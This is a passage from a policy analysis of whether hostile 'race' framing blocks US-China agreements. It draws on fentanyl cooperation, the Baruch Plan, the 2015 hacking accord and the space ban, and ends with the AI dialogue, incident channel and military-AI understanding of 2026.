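The working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024), the delegations discussed police work, precursors, pill presses and traffickers' money. The Chinese government later reported more than a hundred exchanges of information since the start of 2024, but Liu notes that published American accounts are too limited to confirm how much these exchanges achieved.

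In August 2024, a week after the group met in Washington, China announced controls on seven more substances, effective 1 September. The White House (2024) called this China's third major step of this kind since Woodside and noted that three of the seven were critical fentanyl precursors.

Chinese producers had switched to those three chemicals in 2017. The United Nations had put them under international control in November 2022, so China was meeting an existing treaty obligation almost two years late. Under the test proposed by Downs and his co-authors, that makes the controls fairly shallow cooperation, though it matters that China had not acted while cooperation was suspended. A case from November 2024 suggests deeper cooperation. When American prosecutors announced charges against Hubei Aoks, a chemical company, they said that Chinese police had told them about making arrests of their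 own and that the company had been dissolved.

### Tariffs and another bargain

Trump switched to tariffs within two weeks of returning to office, imposing a 10% duty on Chinese goods over fentanyl on 1 February 2025. The White House order, *Imposing Duties To Address the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), accuses the Chinese Communist Party of subsidising exports of the drug and its precursors, and China of "actively sustaining and expanding the business of poisoning our citizens". Less than a year earlier, the State Department had said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was deliberately directing drug shipments to the United States.

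This almost exactly fit the 1998 definition of securitization. Trump named a threat to the nation, declared an emergency and used emergency powers to impose a tariff without going to Congress. In March he doubled the tariff to 20%, saying China had not done enough about fentanyl.

A Chinese foreign ministry official told reporters that Washington should have said a "big thank you" instead of imposing tariffs, according to Fortune (2025), and the ministry accused the United States of "smearing and scapegoating China". But China did not suspend drug cooperation, which it had done in 2022. In June it announced controls on two more precursors, effective on 20 July. It had said in March that it was already preparing these controls, so the tariffs may have had little effect on them.

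Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and made another trade. The White House's *Modifying Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), dated 4 November, cut the fentanyl tariff back to 10%, effective 10 November. That day, China began requiring export licences for 13 precursors going to the United States, Mexico or Canada. The three countries joined a list of destinations that had contained only Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, according to Global Sanctions' *China adds US, Mexico & Canada adds precursor chemicals to export control list* (2025).

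Trump's order and the Chinese rule don't quite match. The order describes a Chinese promise to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and to control others strictly worldwide. The rule covers only exports to the United States, Canada and Mexico, and it lets a company export if it shows that the chemicals have a legal use. As proof, the company needs either a certificate from the importing country's authorities or a guarantee from the buyer, according to China Daily. Chinese officials could stop nearly all shipments or hardly any, depending on how strictly they review the paperwork.

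If anything, American language became more extreme after the deal. In December 2025 Trump designated illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. But Beijing continued to cooperate. In January 2026 the FBI and the Chinese police ministry set up a new working group on drugs, and in February officials held the 11th meeting of an intelligence exchange that began in 2002.

### Cooperation in 2026

China again followed a summit with new controls on precursor chemicals. On 22 May 2026, a week after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, it added three precursors to the 13 that needed licences for export to North America. The Standard's *China adds chemicals to narcotics precursor list after Trump visit* notes that this mirrored the restrictions of the previous November. Two weeks later, Liu testified at a House subcommittee hearing called "Beijing's Poison Pipeline: The CCP's Role in the Fentanyl Crisis".

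Police work became more visible too. In August a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son to prison for selling 123 batches of controlled stimulants abroad, in a case that began with an American tip in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that, also in August, police in Hebei and elsewhere arrested 21 people after the American side passed on information about two suspects in May. The Hebei suspects had dealt in chemicals that China did not yet control, and acting against them takes more work from Chinese police than adding a chemical to the control list. But neither of the year's showpiece cases was about fentanyl. The chemicals in the Hebei case were for synthetic cannabinoids, which dealers had supplied to American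 prisons.

Drug cooperation was among the eight outcomes of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to the state television commentary. On 22 September, just before the summit outcomes were published, China adjusted its export list again and warned companies about medetomidine, a veterinary sedative that American drug officials had found in the fentanyl supply.

### Did the cooperation reduce the supply?

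American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by 34% in 2024, to 47,735, and provisional figures for 2025 show about 37,400. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue that a sudden shortage of fentanyl explains much of the initial fall. They looked for indirect signs of a shortage in American and Canadian government data and in discussions among Reddit users. Liu lists purity, seizures and reports of shortages among the evidence. Deaths also fell in Canada, which is hard to explain by American policy alone.

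The researchers describe the disruption only as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) quotes this passage under a much more confident headline, and Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) changes "possibly" to "likely".

The cooperation that resumed at the Woodside summit cannot have started the decline in overdose deaths, though it may have prolonged it. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, several months before the summit, and China did not control the three critical precursors until September 2024. Chinese authorities could have moved against suppliers earlier in 2023, but they would have done so before they got the delisting, so the bargain would still not have caused the decline.

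Critics doubt that supply alone explains the decline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Science paper excellent but argues against any single cause, pointing also to safer patterns of drug use and to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* notes that total overdose deaths had already peaked in 2022, and that some people attribute the fall to the deaths of many of those most at risk. Liu thinks that Chinese controls may have contributed but that nobody has shown they reduced American deaths. That seems right, so the practical value of the cooperation remains uncertain.

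### The price and the words

The case is more useful as evidence about why governments agree, because the concessions changed while the hostile language did not.

| | What Washington offered | What Beijing did | American language around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Took the forensic institute off the Entity List | Joined a working group, warned exporters and resumed incident reports | Sanctions and indictments against Chinese suppliers the month before |
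| November 2025 | Halved the fentanyl tariff | Required licences for 13 precursors | Trump's accusation that China was sustaining a poisoning business |
| May 2026 | A presidential visit to Beijing | Required licences for three more | A House hearing on "Beijing's Poison Pipeline" two weeks later |

Fearon's method of removing one cause at a time also suggests that lifting the sanctions on the institute mattered more than how Biden spoke about China. If he had spoken warmly in 2023 but kept the sanctions, Beijing would probably have kept refusing, since it had complained about them for months and the State Department agreed that they were the barrier. If he had lifted the sanctions but spoken more harshly, the deal might well have survived, given that China made another one in 2025 with a president who had accused it of poisoning Americans.

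Like the hotline, the renewed cooperation on fentanyl is evidence against the assumption that threat language rules out deals between rivals. But it is weaker evidence about race framing because, as with solar panels, nobody thought that winning a contest over fentanyl would let one country dominate the other.

Threat language was also harder to separate from concessions in 2025 than in 2023. The United States had listed the institute because of a judgement about Xinjiang, and hadn't needed to call fentanyl a Chinese attack to do so. The 2025 tariff depended on Trump's declaration that China's conduct was a national emergency, and it gave him something he could later concede. Liu thinks this pressure may have sped up China's controls, which would mean that threat language helped to produce an agreement. But China was already holding talks and controlling more chemicals in 2024, before the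 tariff, so Trump's concession may have partly been for cooperation that was available anyway.

The claim that hostile language partly blocks cooperation holds up better, because the cooperation is still fairly shallow. Liu says that longer lists of chemicals are only a first test, and that the public record has little evidence of refused licences, customs seizures or blocked payments. Hostile language may be one reason. Another is issue linkage, which would apply even if both sides were polite. Each time Beijing has helped with fentanyl, it has received something in return or improved the mood around a summit. If it solved the problem completely, it would have no more help on fentanyl to offer or suspend the next time it wanted something from Washington.

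## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

The governments in the hotline and fentanyl cases made agreements while describing each other as threats, and the 2014 climate announcement came during a trade dispute over solar panels. But people usually cite these cases because they produced agreements, so the cases can't show how often threat narratives make negotiations fail. They therefore don't settle whether agreements on AI were possible despite race framing.

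In the imaginary experiment described earlier, 100 pairs of rivals negotiate with race framing and reach 10 deals, while 100 pairs without it reach 40. Someone who looked only at the 50 deals could write detailed histories of three reached with race framing and argue that it does no harm. They would have to count the failures to discover that race framing had cut the success rate from 40% to 10%. Someone who looked only at the 150 failures could make the opposite mistake and blame race framing for all 90 that involved it, when it caused only 30 to 40.

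Failures are harder to find than agreements, because governments publicise their agreements, while a proposal that nobody dared to make leaves no record. Three well-known failures help balance the sample: a plan to control atomic energy that was never adopted, an agreement on hacking that weakened over time, and a law that stopped the United States from working with China in space.

### The Baruch Plan

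On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", an appeal to shared risk as strong as any in the AI debate. Under the plan, an international agency would control and inspect atomic work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators.

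The two sides disagreed about what should happen first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, only after each stage of international control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before anything else. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

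The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, but a New York Herald Tribune report from the meeting, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, is dated the 30th. The vote made little difference because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947, the plan had no realistic chance of being adopted.

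Historians know more about Soviet motives in 1946 than anyone outside the Chinese government knows about Chinese motives in 2024. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on documents from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. The next month, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies.

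Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable, although the public record alone could suggest progress towards one. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. Offering a coherent alternative let him criticise the American plan and deny Washington any political benefit from its monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

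Friendlier American language would therefore probably have changed little. The Baruch Plan also suggests caution about both Chinese and American statements on AI safety, since a government can make a reasonable proposal without wanting anyone to accept it.

### The 2015 accord on hacking

Washington obtained the cyber accord by accusing China publicly and threatening it. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* describes how the pressure built. In early 2013 Obama's national security adviser complained of intrusions from China "on an unprecedented scale". In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets from American companies. By the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Obama was ready to sanction Chinese state companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's coming visit to Washington. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu,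 one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues) reports that the governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. At his news conference with Xi, Obama asked, "are words followed by actions?" and did not rule out sanctions (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015).

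For a while they seemed to be. The security company FireEye studied 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected were Chinese. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the company counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

But the accord can't have started the decline, which FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates from mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promise. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking and pressure from the American government. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* describes the same investigation but says the decline coincided with the accord, which helps explain why people credited the accord. The indictments came just before the decline began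 and may have achieved more than the promise. Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect.

The hacking returned, or at least became visible again. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with breaking into the systems of Siemens and two other companies. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was violating the agreement, though according to the South China Morning Post he also thought attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) had found little evidence of blatant violations, partly because the agreement's wording was so ambiguous that violations were hard to demonstrate. For example, stealing from a company that makes technology with both civilian and military uses might count as ordinary spying. An agreement on AI could easily have the same problem.

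Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. Beijing may never have intended to stop, and may have used the accord to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from noisy military units to more skilled spies. That would mean the accord was weak from the start. Or Beijing may have decided it had little to gain from keeping its promise once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. If so, bad relations helped destroy an agreement that threats had helped produce, though Segal and Laskai blame American policies rather than language.

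### The bar on cooperation in space

In 2011 Congress added a clause to NASA's funding law known as the Wolf Amendment, after Representative Frank Wolf. According to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, it forbids NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "develop, design, plan" or carry out any bilateral programme with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from using public money to host Chinese visitors at its facilities. Congress can approve exceptions in advance, but Payload says the clause has in practice brought such work to a complete stall. PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* summarises a bill from the current Congress that would extend the bar to the National Space Council and require agencies to consult the FBI before making exceptions.

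Of all the cases, the space case seems closest to what critics of race framing have in mind. Suspicion of a rival led to a law that barred officials from even planning a joint project without permission. A president could not have removed that obstacle just by using more conciliatory language. However, nobody knows which joint projects the two countries would have agreed on without the law, so the space case needs its own counterfactual.

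Congress did not block the AI talks in this way. The clause that Payload quotes isn't limited to space, and the White House office it names also works on AI policy. But the clause doesn't name the National Security Council or the State Department, whose officials led the American delegation in Geneva.

### Seven cases side by side

The table compares the six cases with AI as it stood at the end of 2025. The entries are judgements, and someone else could reasonably disagree with several of them.

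| | Rival framed as the threat? | Shared danger visible? | Gain if the other side held back? | Could compliance be checked? | Who controlled the activity? | Depth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Increasingly | Yes | Very large | Only with inspectors | Governments | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes, after Cuba | None | Easily | Governments | Thin |
| Space, since 2011 | Yes | Barely | Some | Never tested | Mostly governments | No agreement |
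| Climate, 2014 | Not on emissions | Yes, but slow | Some | Partly | Companies, under regulation | Mostly thin |
| Hacking, 2015 | Yes | Little | Large | Partly | Governments and contractors | Disputed, then decayed |
| Fentanyl, 2023 | Yes | Little; most deaths were in North America | Little | Partly | Companies, under licence | Fairly thin |
| AI, 2023–2025 | Yes | Disputed | Disputed, perhaps very large | Disputed | Mostly companies | Thin |

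Hostile framing doesn't rule out agreement. Governments framed the rival as the threat in the hotline, space, hacking and fentanyl cases, and three of those four led to some kind of agreement. A common fear doesn't guarantee agreement either, since the Baruch case produced none even though everyone could see the danger.

What a side could gain if only the other held back seems to explain the results better than framing does. There was no agreement where that gain was very large, and the agreement decayed where it was large. The hotline has lasted longest, and neither side could gain by breaking it. But it was also the easiest promise to check, and it followed the most frightening crisis, so the table can't show which of these mattered.

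Fearon's formula gives 6 − 5 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom for six cases and five possible causes. Adding one more cause, such as the need for a Senate vote, makes the number negative. Even if each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

The table is even less informative about framing, because framing hardly varies across the cases. Climate is the only case in which governments did not describe the rival as the threat on the subject being negotiated, and it differs from the others in several other ways, including a danger that develops over decades. Isolating the effect of framing would require two negotiations that were otherwise alike. The closest are negotiations on the same subject at different times. China made a deal on fentanyl in both 2023 and 2025, and American language about the drug was harsher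 in 2025. But the United States also had a different president in 2025 and offered something different.

Some of these cases also influenced each other. Obama and Xi made both the climate announcement and the cyber accord, ten months apart, and they promised more climate measures at the news conference where they announced the accord. The accord included plans for a cybercrime hotline, an idea with a Cold War precedent. Counting these cases as independent therefore overstates the evidence. The sample is also unrepresentative, even with three famous failures added to the three famous successes.

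### Questions outside the data

Having more cases would help only if some of them resembled AI. King and Zeng warn in *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) that some counterfactual questions are so far from the data that the answer comes almost entirely from the researcher's assumptions. If a statistical model estimates that each extra year of education raises a person's income by $1,000, it also implies that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000. The usual measures of uncertainty don't reveal how unreliable the second figure is, because they are calculated as if the model were right.

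They suggest a simple check of whether the imagined case lies among the real ones or beyond them. With two variables, each real case is like a nail on a corkboard, with a rubber band stretched around all the nails. Answering a question about a point inside the band is interpolation. Answering one about a point outside it is extrapolation, which depends much more on assumptions.

King and Zeng applied the check to research on the effects of democracy. Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 was inside the band because there had been autocracies that otherwise resembled Poland, while Canada becoming one in 1996 was outside it because no autocracy was similar enough to Canada. They then imagined every autocracy in their data as a full democracy and every full democracy as an autocracy. Only 28.4% of these changes fell inside the band, although researchers had been drawing conclusions from such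 comparisons for decades.

The same check can be done roughly for agreements between rivals. Suppose someone scores each case from 0 to 10, first for how much one side gains if the other holds back, and then for how easily each side can check on the other. These scores are invented:

- Hotline: gain 1, checking 9
- Climate: gain 3, checking 6
- Fentanyl: gain 2, checking 4
- Hacking: gain 6, checking 4
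- Baruch Plan: gain 9, checking 2

Space is left out because the two countries never made a promise about it, so there was nothing to check. The five points form a long, thin triangle, with the hotline, fentanyl and the Baruch Plan at the corners and the other two cases inside.

People disagree about where AI belongs. Someone who thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate permanently, and that cheating would be easy to hide, might give AI a 9 for gain and a 2 for checking, in the same corner as the Baruch Plan. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, are more hopeful about checking, arguing that the most powerful systems will probably need large, conspicuous industrial facilities and that the two governments need to watch only the best models. If they are right but a lead is still worth a great deal, AI might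 score 8 for gain and 7 for checking. Some other cases score that high on one measure, but none does on both, so AI would be far outside the band.

The evidence is poor whether AI belongs near the Baruch Plan or in the more hopeful position. The first position has one case, the Baruch Plan itself, which failed at least partly because Stalin wanted a bomb, and the second has none. Neither has a pair of negotiations, one with race framing and one without, that would show what difference the framing makes. The climate, hotline and fentanyl cases all have gains of 3 or less, so relying on them alone would mean extrapolating to either position.

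How well the historical cases fit AI can also change. King and Zeng found that Haiti's move from partial to full democracy was within the range of the data in the early 1990s but well outside it by 1996, because conditions in the country had worsened. Similarly, better ways to monitor data centres, or a sudden American lead, would change which historical cases AI resembles.

One objection is that this check was designed for large statistical datasets, and that a good theory can support claims beyond the data, as when astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng's reply to critics, accepts that the check matters less to a researcher who is certain of the correct model, but points out that researchers usually aren't. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) calls extrapolation a longstanding concern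 and notes that statisticians commonly use methods that limit it, such as comparing a country with a weighted average of other real countries. International relations has no theory comparable to the astronomers', so arguments about AI diplomacy have more reason to stay close to the cases.

### How leaders misuse analogies

Politicians seldom check a historical case this way before they use it. Yuen Foong Khong, who studied the claim that Britain should have confronted Hitler at Munich, became known for his work on how American leaders reasoned about Vietnam. In 1965, when Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to intervene on a large scale, he wrote to himself, "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson did not listen.

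Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, explains why the comparison was so powerful. At Munich in 1938, Neville Chamberlain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and Johnson's generation believed that this had made a world war inevitable. By calling Vietnam another Munich, Johnson implied that the stakes were high, that fighting was right and that it would work. The comparison also included the unproven assumption that Hitler would have stopped if Britain had been firmer. Khong argues that analogies in general draw attention to what two situations have in common and hide how they differ.

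Both sides of the AI debate use analogies like this. Americans who want a Manhattan Project for AI draw on the story of their country racing a terrible enemy to a weapon and winning. But Allied investigators found at the end of the war that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. People who want an AI hotline draw on the story of two frightened governments finding a sensible fix. That story tends to obscure a difference between the two countries, which is that Moscow used its hotline when war broke out in 1967, while Beijing has several times declined to answer.

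Khong also describes a more careful use of history. In 2019 Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, who also went on to advise Biden, rejected the Cold War as a model for dealing with China because they thought containment was unlikely to work. They still recommended some Cold War tools, including military hotlines and arms control. Borrowing particular tools is better than adopting the whole analogy, but whether a tool works can still depend on the conditions around it. In 2023, for example, when Sullivan was in the White House, Beijing refused the American call about the balloon.

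The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that reasoning by analogy has the same logical weakness whether someone is choosing where to take a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq. Two situations may share many features and still turn out differently. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a "perfect analogy" a contradiction in terms. Since every analogy compares things that differ, a critic has to show that a difference would affect the result. Private companies build most advanced AI, for example, but private companies also sell fentanyl precursors, and China still controlled more of those chemicals when it wanted to.

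### What a counterexample can refute

Despite these problems, the cases can still disprove general claims. For example, the 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union disproves the claim that rivals who speak of threats cannot agree. Selection bias doesn't matter here because one counterexample is enough, however it was chosen, and no extrapolation is needed because the claim covers all rivals.

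These cases also provide counterexamples to other sweeping claims. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that governments don't always cooperate once they see a common danger, and the cyber accord shows that public accusations and threats can lead to an agreement. The 2014 climate announcement shows that rivals sometimes make pledges to each other without a verification procedure.

But careful critics of race framing don't make such a sweeping claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that cooperation on AI faces other obstacles. Someone with their view can say that race framing makes agreement less likely. A few agreements reached despite hostile language don't refute that, just as a few smokers who live to 90 don't show that smoking is harmless.

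The agreements in the table also don't refute the narrower claim that only belief in a final victory blocks a deal, because none of them concerned a contest that was expected to end in one. The Baruch Plan comes closest to testing this claim, but the United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946, and that advantage could have prevented agreement regardless of what anyone said about it.

Race framing, unlike most other hostile language, includes a claim about how much a country would lose by holding back. Trump makes that claim when he says that whoever wins AI wins. When he accused China of poisoning Americans, he was not saying that the United States would lose anything by signing an agreement. For AI, then, the table's questions about framing and about gain partly overlap. Without race framing, officials might see less to lose from restraint, but the fentanyl and hotline cases can't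 show how much difference that would make.

An agreement can make sense even for countries that believe the winner takes everything. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should. Goldstein and Salib accept, for the sake of argument, the enormous stakes that supporters of racing describe, and still conclude that two countries that are roughly level should cooperate.

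They consider the objection that AI has no fixed finish line and that a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards, for instance if AI starts to speed up its own development. They reply that each step is then worth most to a country that is already well ahead and least when the two are almost level. Their argument still depends on each side being able to see that the other has stopped racing. If the argument holds, American officials who believed they were well ahead of China had more reason to refuse a deal than officials who thought the race was close.

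## What do the AI understandings of 2026 show?

Goldstein and Salib's reasoning implies that a government that thinks it is far ahead in AI has little reason to make a deal. In 2026 American officials repeatedly said that they were far ahead of China and had to stay there, yet they reached several understandings on AI with Beijing between May and November. These understandings are more direct evidence on the blocking claim than the historical cases, because they involve the same two countries, the same subject and plenty of race framing.

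### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Five weeks later Trump went to Beijing for a state visit, the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). He and Xi discussed AI, and on 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on it.

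The White House had still not formally announced the AI dialogue when Guo spoke, according to Geopolitechs, although it had published its results of the visit two days earlier in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). American confirmation came from two television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He described Mythos as a "step function jump" in power and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months.

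Trump was vaguer when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. He replied, "That could be. We talked about it." He added that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", then said he did want some.

Specialists differed on what the visit had achieved. Fudan University's commentary said it had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. In July, former American officials argued that the United States had a competitive reason to talk to China, because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

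### The September deal

The first talks took place in the United States on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. A few days before, Bessent had said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). Afterwards he called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Chinese state media described the talks with the customary phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

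The talks were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue held under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In Geneva in 2024, the White House and the State Department had met with the Chinese foreign ministry. This time the Treasury led the American side, and the agenda also included tariffs.

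Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although before the presidents met, American officials had announced plans for an incident line. Late on 25 September, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which listed two results on AI: the countries had established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and they would set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

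Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results the next day. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations blamed a lack of time and said the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then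 settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

### Shenzhen and the missing session

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

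The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for AI. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not, depending on what counts as major.

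The Chinese account mentions no such understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and always keep it under human control. He could be referring generally to the military understanding, but he had used nearly the same words in Washington two months earlier, so this is weak confirmation. The omission in 2026 doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, because Beijing also left some points out of its first account of the 2024 Lima meeting and published them hours later. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

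The American and Chinese versions compare as follows:

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| May: the talks | No formal announcement at first; Bessent spoke of a protocol on non-state actors | A government-to-government dialogue on AI |
| September: name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
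| September: incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| November: military use | Humans involved in decisions; no autonomous AI for major action | Not mentioned; AI should stay under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are nearly identical except in what they call AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the two governments did not set up a dialogue about machines that far surpass people. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI", and Xinhua's report from Shenzhen uses "super intelligence" only when summarizing what Trump said.

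It is unclear whether officials ever held the session promised for November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for a date, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department responsible, according to Beijing Daily. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as due. So did Gilad Abiri in Caixin a week later, after the presidents had met. Neither government seems to have announced a session since then. They may have met quietly, they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the session, or they may have missed the date, as Sullivan and Wang did with the second round they planned in 2024.

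### Race talk and chip controls continued

None of this followed a change in how American leaders described AI. In the Fox interview where he discussed guardrails, Trump also said the United States was leading China "by a lot in the AI race" and would win it. In September, shortly before Xi's visit, he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). When he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

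Bessent used both kinds of security language. He spoke of "shared risks" before the September talks, and in November he told his New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction, because he thought keeping a human involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

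The chip restrictions continued too. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted several South-East Asian companies, including Megaspeed.

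Around the same time, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI without China. Mao Ning responded that nobody should divide the field along ideological lines or form exclusive blocs, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian.

Trump's remark about guardrails doesn't help to choose between the blocking claim and the view that competition itself makes limits hard to agree on, because it fits both about equally well. He gives competition as the reason, not the way people describe it. If he is right that the two countries are competing for something valuable, guardrails would be hard to agree on even if nobody used the word "race". Critics can reply that he sees the competition this way because companies and officials have told him for years that the winner takes everything.

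An expert explanation of the September results has the same problem. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but "have both professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. This could mean that AI really is valuable in that competition, or that saying so in public has limited what the two governments can do.

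### What else changed in 2026

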